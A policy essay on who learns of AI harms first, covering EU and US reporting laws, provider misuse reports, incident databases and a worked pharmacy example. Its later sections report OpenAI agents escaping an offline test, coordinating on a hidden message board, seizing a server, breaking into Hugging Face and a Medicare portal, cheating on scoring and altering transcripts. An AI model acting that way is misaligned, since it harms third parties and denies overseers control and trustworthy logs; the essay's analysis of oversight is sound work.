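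Europe defines a serious incident more broadly than the American states do in one respect, because serious harm to one person's health is enough. If the developer learned that its model had caused the pharmacy customer's overdose, it might well have to report the overdose. The pharmacy can also go directly to the regulator. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office has opened a channel for businesses that build on a general-purpose model to report suspected violations by the model's provider.

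It is less clear whether a developer must report a security breach at its own company. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Stolen model files may cause none of these for months, when a warning would be most useful. Kwon and Casper (2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*) read the code of practice as requiring signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model. If so, the code requires more than the Act's definition appears to, and a company that has not signed could argue that it need not report a theft that caused no further harm. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed, so few companies are in this position. But it may be hard to fine a signatory for failing to report something that only the code covers.

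### Models that never leave the company

Regulators find out about models on sale without having to ask, because researchers test them, journalists write about them and customers complain. A model used only inside the developer's company produces none of these signals. Kwon and Casper point out that this upsets the normal order of regulation, in which an official first establishes that the law covers a company's activity and then demands the details. To establish that the law covers an internal model, the official needs to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and how the company uses it, but has no power to demand this information until the law is known to apply.

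Their clearest example is a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would make developers of advanced AI hand over code, training data and model files on request. But its ban on non-compliant models applies only when a developer makes a model available outside the company. A developer could use a powerful model internally for years, arguably breaking the law throughout, and officials would have no reason to request anything unless an employee spoke up.

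This circular problem is easier to solve than it sounds, at least for the largest companies, because few companies can train frontier models and most of them are famous. New York and Illinois will also require large developers to register. (Kwon and Casper wrote before Illinois passed its law.) But the registration forms ask for names, addresses, owners and contact details, not a list of models, so officials will know that a company is covered without knowing which models it is running.

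The revenue threshold also leaves out well-funded developers with little revenue. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a frontier model and use it only for its own research. Because investment is not revenue, the start-up would not count as a large developer and would not have to publish a framework or send in summaries of internal risks. It would still have to report critical safety incidents.

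Kwon and Casper mainly complain that nobody can verify the summaries companies do send. The companies describe their own models, and the laws don't require them to provide the test data behind a summary. Another weakness is that a developer has to summarise "any assessment" of internal risk, so one that assesses little has little to send. The developer must follow a framework that describes how it assesses these risks, but it writes that framework itself.

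Kwon and Casper also criticise California and New York for not defining "extensive" internal use, but that matters less than they suggest. The word appears only in the requirement that frameworks cover the review of risk assessments before a company starts using a model extensively. The duty to send summaries does not depend on that word.

The point about gradual change is stronger. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it further on company data and connecting it to more tools. The company decides which changes are big enough to require a new disclosure. If it ignores any change that improves the model's performance by less than 5%, and makes 20 changes that each improve it by 3%, the model ends up 81% better without a new disclosure.

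European law may cover internal models more fully, but nobody has tested this. The Act refers to putting an AI system into service for a company's "own use", and one of its recitals treats a model built into such a system as if it were on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internal models would therefore be covered. If they are right, a developer might also have to send the AI Office the detailed report on evaluations that the code requires when a model goes on the market. But elsewhere in their paper they assume the office would mostly get only a high-level description of the company's procedures for purely internal models. Under either reading, a model used only in an American office might fall outside the Act.

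Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duties on what a model does, such as doing work the company relies on, or on how much computing power the company uses to run it. Computing power is easier to verify but may not track risk. A simpler first step would be to require companies to list their models, including those in internal use, on their registration forms. The state already knows which companies must register, so it could demand the list without first finding the models.

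### Employees who know

An employee can tell a regulator that an internal model exists. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish covered employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act, if they have reasonable cause to believe so. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over them. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

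Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates on the investigation, and share the concerns with directors every quarter. California's law already included all three features, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois's version of this process as going beyond California's.

Both states cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed something alarming while training a model might not qualify, and would then have to rely on general whistleblower law. Under the first ground, the danger must also be serious, so an employee who only thought the company's tests were too weak would probably have no protection. She could use the second ground if the company had promised better tests in its framework, since breaking that promise violates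 the Act. A vague framework therefore weakens employees' protection as well as the regulator's power.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In Europe, people who work with providers can report possible violations through the AI Office's confidential online tool.

Employees can also tell officials which documents to ask for. Kwon and Casper think regulators' powers to demand information fall short on this point. But an employee can reveal only what somebody at the company knows. Kwon and Casper note that she must also recognise the problem, realise that it matters legally and accept the risk to her career. If nobody ran the dosing test in the pharmacy customers' language, she has no result to report, though she could perhaps report that the test wasn't run.

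### What governments have received so far

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Commission says that in the meantime, the AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions with them about how to improve their practices.

Some companies did not comply during that year. The Act requires every provider to publish a summary of the data it used to train its model, following the Commission's template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI as of March 2026. Of the five summaries they assessed, mostly from open-source developers, only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. Small teams had managed the task, so the work involved can't explain why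 some of the richest companies in the industry had not done it. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies took advantage of the year without enforcement.

The Commission can now respond through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can order a provider to comply, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw its model. It may first open a formal dialogue, and if the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. Just before enforcement began, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office was expected to start with safety and security problems common to all providers, so training data may have to wait.

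From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents. The report may contain little more than a count of incidents, and a low count will be hard to interpret. Suppose there are five developers and each has a reportable incident once every five years on average. The state would expect one incident report a year but would receive none in about 37% of years. If incidents became twice as common, it would still receive none in about 14% of years. A first count of zero would therefore be weak evidence that the models are safe, even if every developer obeyed the law.

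### Whether uniform reports reveal anything

Fryer, who would let companies choose between an auditor and strict liability, argues that requiring every company to disclose the same things produces paperwork and reveals nothing. Careful and careless developers can both publish a framework full of sensible procedures, so a reader can't tell from the framework which kind of developer wrote it. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) offers some support. It scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and found that the law aligned only partially or vaguely with those it examined.

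The charge fits the frameworks and the internal-use summaries well, but it fits incident reports badly because a company files one only when something has happened. Uniformity has an advantage that is missing from Fryer's argument. Blankvoort and colleagues could grade training-data summaries from different developers because the Commission had given everyone the same template. And when every company has to publish, a company's failure to do so is easier to interpret than it is under a voluntary scheme. Drug regulators also demand much the same things from every company, and Turner and colleagues learned a great deal from the results. But the FDA gets protocols and full trial results, while American states will get summaries that the companies write themselves.

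The laws can make even routine paperwork useful later. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer violates its own framework. State law also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which should make companies less reluctant to file them. But SB 53 does not prevent a company's own copy from being used in a lawsuit, so the fear of helping plaintiffs that Ramakrishnan describes may still discourage frank reports.

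The American penalty of a million dollars is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The maximum European fine for a company with revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million. A developer that expected a damaging report to cost it more than a million dollars in lost business or lawsuits might choose not to file it and risk the American penalty, especially if it was unlikely to be caught.

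Illinois's audits address the problem of unverifiable summaries. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its procedures work as intended. But a company with vague promises could pass its audit easily, so frameworks also need a minimum standard for what they contain. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, notes that the state's new office can make rules, so New York may be able to set this standard without another statute.

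## What providers, deployers and users see after release

Most of the information collected under the new laws is what developers write about their own models. After release, providers, deployers, users and victims also see what a model does, but each sees only part of it, as in the pharmacy example.

### How a provider studies conversations nobody reads

Nobody could read every conversation with a popular model, and customers would object if a company tried. Anthropic built Clio, a system that describes groups of conversations without showing its analysts any single one. Clio uses four language models in turn, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from summaries like Clio's. The first model notes a few facts about each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details. The second converts the notes into lists of numbers, with similar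 lists for similar meanings, and a standard statistical method then groups the notes whose lists are similar. The third writes a summary of each group. The fourth grades each summary for privacy, from 1 if it contains names or places to 5 if it contains only general details.

*Clio* (2024) explains that the system also arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can narrow from writing help in general to help with a dark comedy. The analyst can also sort the groups by language. In the pharmacy example, Anthropic could notice a rise in medical questions in a rare language without anyone reading a customer's question.

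Clio would probably miss the dosing error itself, because conversations with wrong doses and right doses are on the same topic. To protect customers' privacy, Clio also discards small groups of conversations, which hides rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a small group. If an error occurred once in a million conversations, Anthropic would need about 50 million conversations to collect 50 examples, and Clio would still have to put all 50 in the same group.

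### What the threat reports count

To catch criminals, Anthropic uses automated checks to flag suspicious accounts, which investigators then examine. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 actions to a public catalogue of attack techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

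These percentages cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and had enough detail about to classify. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their scoring method also allows for how little a provider knows about what attackers achieve. Traditional formulas multiply threat by impact, so an attacker with no known victim scores zero. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead, because Anthropic may have evidence that someone built working malware but none that they used it.

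The newest report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so the report doesn't measure how common misuse is. In one case, suspected Russian spies used Claude to rebuild their malware whenever security software detected it. They also tampered with the systems of at least three companies that run hotel wifi, so that guests' devices connected to the spies' servers. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted. Microsoft had published its own report on the hotel method in July.

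OpenAI has published reports on malicious uses of its models since February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes seven operations. One was a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that sent young Indonesian men from a fake dating service to a chatbot and then to human "mentors". The scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports estimating how much money each victim could still pay. Their messages suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, because its main evidence was what the scammers had typed.

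In one influence campaign, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the difference depended mostly on things like the popularity of the accounts that posted them. A provider that had only the text could not have told which posts succeeded. OpenAI's investigators found out by searching social media, which any outsider with the text could also have done.

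### Where the provider's view stops

Sometimes the provider can't see how its model is used, or can't review past conversations. A business's contract may require the provider to delete its conversations as soon as the model has answered. Automatic checks can still block a dangerous request when it arrives, but nobody can search the deleted conversations after a complaint. If a cloud company resells access to a model and keeps the conversations on its own servers, the developer depends on the reseller to look for problems. If somebody downloads an open-weight model, the only records are those that person chooses to keep.

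Attackers can also hide behind a real customer. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a company's access key to an AI model and used it for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed another business. The provider would have seen traffic that appeared to come from the key's owner, which may have had little reason to check how the key was being used.

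People who misuse AI often use more than one model. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video generators. A request for a video prompt can look innocent, and the company whose model generates the video doesn't know who wrote the prompt or why.

The February report has the best example of how much a provider can miss. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. Later the same user asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the group's own computers. If the user had edited the reports with one of those models instead, OpenAI would have known only about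 the refused request.

Refusals and bans can therefore look more effective to the provider than they are. They slow attackers down and may stop people who lack an alternative. But a count of blocked requests measures only what the provider prevented on its own service, which may be very different from what it prevented overall.

### What deployers, users and victims notice

A deployer has fewer conversations than the provider but knows more about each. The pharmacy chain can compare its assistant's advice with the prescription, ask a pharmacist whether the dose was right, and see whether the customer came back with a problem. It will find out quickly if the assistant fails often. *AI Incident Roundup*, from a public collection of AI harms called the AI Incident Database, lists a case in which Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images (Atherton,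 2026). One company's complaints are enough to reveal a fault of that size, but they are nearly useless for detecting one that affects a single customer every other year. The deployer also can't tell whether other businesses using the same model have had the same complaint.

Some users notice a failure immediately. In November, Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a routine editing task, according to an entry in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. He later recovered the files. The pharmacy's customer asked about the dose because she didn't know it, so she was less able to notice an error.

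Even with feedback, users learn slowly which AI systems to trust. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had people complete three tasks, such as deciding whether a hotel review was fake, over ten rounds. In each round, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Participants with no information about the systems used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were, and they improved only slightly with practice.

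Showing participants each system's accuracy score helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, even though the score left out another measure of quality. But even when participants could see exactly which systems were poor, and many were, they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with always delegating. The experiment used simple tasks with clear right answers, so it probably overstates how much people learn from experience with medical advice. It suggests that a single published score would help the pharmacy's customers more than their own conversations with the assistant would.

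Victims who never used the model know least. A hotel guest whose phone connected to the spies' server had no reason to think an AI system had helped set it up. The same spies read Ukrainian officials' WhatsApp messages and turned off read receipts so that the officials wouldn't notice. A man in Washington state reportedly lost $13,000 to someone using an imitation of his daughter's voice. The database's editors could only describe the voice as "purportedly" AI-generated, and the entry's title doesn't identify the model.

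### Counting harms from the news

Incident databases try to bring these scattered observations together. The AI Incident Database started in 2020, and its human editors review submissions drawn mostly from journalism. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Atherton reported in February that the editors had added 108 entries from November 2025 through January 2026. The entry numbers imply that they added another 109 from February through April, and they added 148 from May through July.

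Atherton warns against reading these totals as a measure of harm. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because he noticed stories about fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. Another entry concerns a patient who had a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023, when an AI-enabled navigation system allegedly misled the surgeon. That case took three years to reach the database, and Our World in Data cautions that the counts for past years keep changing because of such delays.

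The mix of entries also depends on who records the incidents. Nineteen of the 148 involve errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records. Judges publish their rulings when lawyers submit invented cases, so these mistakes are easy to find. Chatbots' dosing errors are harder to find because pharmacists don't publish similar records. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies the database's entries, finds that about half involve systems that generate video, voices or images. Some of this output, such as a fake video of a politician, is public from the start. According to the repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 2% of the entries concern harm before a model's release, probably because journalists know little about what happens inside the companies.

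The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tracks AI incidents automatically. Its monitor starts from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and picks out events connected with AI. Language models then classify each event as an incident, in which AI caused harm; a hazard, in which it plausibly could cause harm; or neither. Entries collected before November 2024 came from older methods, and the OECD is reclassifying them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reports about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another. The monitor's total rose from about 17,629, when its newest entry was from 14 September, to about 18,935, when its newest was from 10 November. That is roughly 23 added entries a day, though some may describe older events.

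Stanford HAI reports that monthly incidents in the OECD's monitor reached 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. At that average, the OECD would count about 3,900 a year, eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in 2025. The totals differ because of how many languages each source covers, whether people or software choose the entries, and what each counts as an incident. The hazards labelled by the OECD's software in November included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components and a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs. The software classed 850 planned job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident. As of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

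The software can also count one event twice. It gathers articles about an event for four days, and the OECD says that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. A harm that comes to light slowly, for example through a lawsuit, is more likely to be counted twice than a robotaxi crash.

Trends are no easier to interpret. The OECD notes that incidents have recently had more press coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The first could mean that journalists are more interested in the subject, and the second that they write more about AI in general. Neither measures the rate of harm, which would require knowing how much people use AI and for what. Press-based databases are good at showing that a kind of harm exists, often before officials have a category for it, but a regulator that used their totals to judge whether AI was getting safer would mostly be measuring press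 coverage.

### One use in a million

An invented example shows who could detect a rare harm. Suppose 200 businesses, including the pharmacy chain, build assistants on the same model. Each handles 600,000 conversations a year, which makes 120 million in total. If one conversation in a million leads to a serious overdose, there are 120 overdoses a year. One victim in ten realises the assistant was at fault and complains to the business, and one overdose in a hundred gets into the news.

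| Observer | What reaches them in a year | Could they see a pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| One customer | One overdose | No |
| One business | On average 0.6 overdoses and 0.06 complaints | Hardly ever |
| The provider | 120 bad answers among 120 million conversations | Only if it is looking for dosing errors |
| An incident database | About one news story | Probably not |
| An office that gets every business's complaints | 12 complaints | Yes, if they contain enough detail |

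In a given year, 94% of the businesses receive no complaint. The chance that at least one of the 200 receives two is about 29%, and a typical business would wait 50 years for its third complaint. The office that gets all the complaints would have three after about three months. This difference arises without anyone hiding anything, as with the drug companies' separate trials.

A business could test its assistant, but it would have to check about three million answers to have a 95% chance of finding the fault. That is five years of its own conversations and nine days of the provider's. Even the provider could not have pharmacists check them all, because that would take 50,000 hours at a minute per answer. It would need software to pick out suspicious answers first. If the software caught 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged one in every thousand good ones, it would flag about 108 real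 errors and 120,000 good answers a year. Checking them would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one pharmacist.

That would be cheap for a large provider, but it would have to think to look for dosing errors among the thousands of mistakes a model might make. Software that reads the rare language badly would also miss the errors that matter. The provider's records are much more useful once somebody has complained, because a provider that knew the drug and the language could quickly find most of the cases in a year of conversations. But the businesses have the complaints, so finding the fault early depends on combining these with the provider's records.

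Some complaints are also mistaken. If each business received five mistaken complaints a year about doses, a dozen real ones would raise the central office's total from about 1,000 to about 1,012. Such totals vary by about 32 from year to year by chance, so the office couldn't detect the problem from the total. It would need the details of individual cases, as the FDA's experts did, to notice that a dozen complaints involved the same drug and the same language.

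If 60 of the 200 businesses either run a downloaded copy of the model or have contracts that require immediate deletion, the provider could find at most 84 of the 120 cases. It could still fix its own service and warn the customers with deletion contracts, but it might not know who was running the copies.

Making the businesses liable would do little about this fault. Suppose that each overdose causes $50,000 of harm and that only the victims who complain sue. Each business would expect to owe $3,000 a year, too little to justify much of an investigation. If the provider were liable instead, it would expect to owe $600,000 a year, perhaps enough to make it employ the pharmacist, or $6 million if every victim sued. So there is a good case for making the provider liable for faults in the model, since only the provider would find it worthwhile to look for them. But it would still find the fault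 sooner if the businesses had to pass on their complaints, and the provider's liability gives them no reason to do that.

### Getting the observations to one place

Companies already collect much of this information. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, points to user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, which companies keep without calling them incidents. From the start he wanted companies and governments to contribute their own records, but he writes that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped. Like Ramakrishnan, he blames the fear that written records will help plaintiffs. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other suits were waiting on the result. McGregor expects courts to treat AI systems as products in the same way.

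He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without creating records that increase liability. That might well make products safer, but it would keep the knowledge inside the company, where regulators and competitors with the same fault couldn't use it. The advice is all the more telling because he has spent years trying to get incidents published.

He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because officials have decades of experience collecting reports of software flaws and companies resist security reporting less. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a wider range of terms, including hazards and misuse, and create a path towards federal reporting. Bloomberg Government quotes him arguing that companies should support official statistics because, without them, the public will blame the most responsible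 company for harm done by the least responsible. Starting with security is politically sensible, but it would leave out cases like that of the pharmacy's customer.

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, draw on reporting systems in other fields and criticize the lack of a concerted US effort to compile AI incidents. Governments also lack the usage data needed to calculate how often incidents occur. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that they know little about how different industries use AI, although the US Census Bureau does survey businesses about it. An official who received 12 complaints about AI pharmacy assistants would want to know whether those assistants had handled one million conversations or a hundred million, and only the providers and the pharmacies would have that figure.

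For medical harm, it might be easier to start with the reports that doctors already send to drug regulators. Adding a question about whether the patient had followed an AI system's advice would cost little. It would reach people who never complain to the pharmacy, and it wouldn't depend on a company admitting anything. The regulator would then need to ask the provider to search its conversations, but the provider couldn't do this if a contract had required it to delete them.

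## Who learned first in the AI incidents of 2026

The pharmacy example was hypothetical, but four incidents from 2026 show where evidence of harm actually collected, because companies and officials have since published many of the dates. In each, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) entered another organisation's computers without permission. In at least three, the developer was testing or training the models, so it did not depend on a deployer or customer to tell it what its models were doing.

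| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | When the developer understood | When the victim knew | When a government heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | 20 July | By 13 July (that it was OpenAI: 20 July) | By 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI searched its old records | By 12 August | 11 September, when staff saw OpenAI's email | 11 September, since the victim is a government agency; the prime minister's office about 19 September |
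| Anthropic models in three organisations | From April | Anthropic announced it | 30 July at the latest | | 30 July at the latest |
| Gemini model in three companies | May | A press report | About 19 September at the latest | | About 19 September at the latest |

The dates given for Anthropic and Google are when they made public statements, and either company may have known much earlier. A public statement doesn't show when the victims found out, so the victims' cells are blank.

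### Hugging Face noticed a week before OpenAI

In July OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws, on several models with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they reached the internet and, on Saturday 11 July, got into Hugging Face. According to Dubach, who summarises the company's technical report on the attack, Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July.

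Hugging Face detected the attack with a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company also said it had changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had caused some delay.

Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose. It thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one, but both guesses were wrong, and OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack. Nobody at OpenAI had realised this when the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

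OpenAI found out because the agents also attacked its own computers. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity on an internal server. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and it told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they found the connection within a day of comparing records.

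Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, so a government heard about it before the developer, OpenAI, understood it, but that government did not know who was responsible. OpenAI came forward on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Until OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's public account left open the possibility that it had.

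### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

OpenAI had been seeing signs of trouble for more than six weeks. According to its technical report, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages in May on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May, some were using that server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and some of the unauthorised internet access around then.

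On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity then crashed the server, and on 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and told its manufacturer about the flaw the agents had exploited. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

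OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Knowledge was scattered within the company, much as it was between the pharmacy and its suppliers. Some staff had seen the agents talking to each other, while others were repairing the server those agents had taken over.

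In a lawsuit, all of this might count as the company's knowledge. The advice of 27 June would be strong evidence for a plaintiff, because it shows that OpenAI had linked the activity to a particular test two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue. Fear of such evidence could make a company connect its teams' observations sooner or, as Ramakrishnan expects, make staff more careful about what they write down. OpenAI published the advice itself, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported it the same day.

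OpenAI also claims that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the system would catch something new. An alert also has to lead to action, and in June people decided to carry on even though the tool had worked.

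### What only the developer could explain

Hugging Face reconstructed most of what happened on its side without OpenAI's help. It recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a blog post quoting the company's technical report. The actions came from logs the agents had left on a computing service they used for the attack.

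The company used AI to analyse the records in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the work. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers. A victim without the equipment or skill to run such a model would have learned much less.

Hugging Face even had clues to the motive. According to Schneier's post, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym and a related test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

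But the main reasons for the attack were in OpenAI's records. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents gained nothing by continuing. Hugging Face could not have learned any of this from its own servers.

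Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) had said the models were trying to obtain the test solutions, and in its August account it still called looking up solutions online a primary driver.

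The two explanations suggest different precautions. If agents are looking for the answers, the developer can block access to them. If agents are trying to fool the scoring because a task is impossible, the developer needs to remove impossible tasks or give agents an acceptable way to give up. Even people who have read the logs may therefore disagree about what to fix.

The logs were also hard to rely on. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Some of the OpenAI agents had also learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained such a substitution, always on a small scale. A developer that uses logs to learn what its models did may have to allow for the possibility that the models altered them.

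Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check on who inside the company knew what. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own network or the company's response. The dates of the warnings in May, June and early July therefore rest on OpenAI's account. The company had little reason to invent embarrassing warnings, but it could have left others out. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked the company for a briefing because they were concerned that it had seemingly failed to detect the attack as it happened.

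### 84 days from break-in to email

On 18 June (19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The agent took public and non-public data. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, learned of this from OpenAI in September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

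Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates each step of the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November at a senator's request. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a flaw. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

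For up to 55 days after the break-in, apparently nobody knew about it. For the next 30 days or more, OpenAI knew and Australia did not. Then part of the Australian government knew and the rest did not. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened only the second period. OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely or search its records sooner to shorten the first. The length of the third depended on how Australian officials passed on the news.

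Kwon gave the hearing two reasons for the middle period. OpenAI had wanted to establish more facts before it contacted anyone, and its staff had seen the matter as a technical problem to raise with technical counterparts. He conceded that neither reason was good enough. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the break-in before they were ready, so OpenAI, which knew first, had some control over when the public found out.

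Services Australia could check for itself that the flaw existed. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, but it based this on its own review. Unless the agency's server logs went back to June and recorded enough detail, the agency had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the AI agent had read.

OpenAI found the Medicare case only after Hugging Face had caught its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI found it while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, and that the review now goes back to November 2025. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. The threat of a Medicare lawsuit could hardly have justified that expense, because the data were non-sensitive statistics, so the damages would probably have been small, and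 the victim didn't know it had a claim.

The delay was avoidable, though. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* quotes Kwon as saying that OpenAI now monitors training in real time, which allowed it to warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This shows that a developer can learn of such an event within days if it has set up monitoring beforehand, although OpenAI might be slower when it is under less public scrutiny.

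### Anthropic and Google

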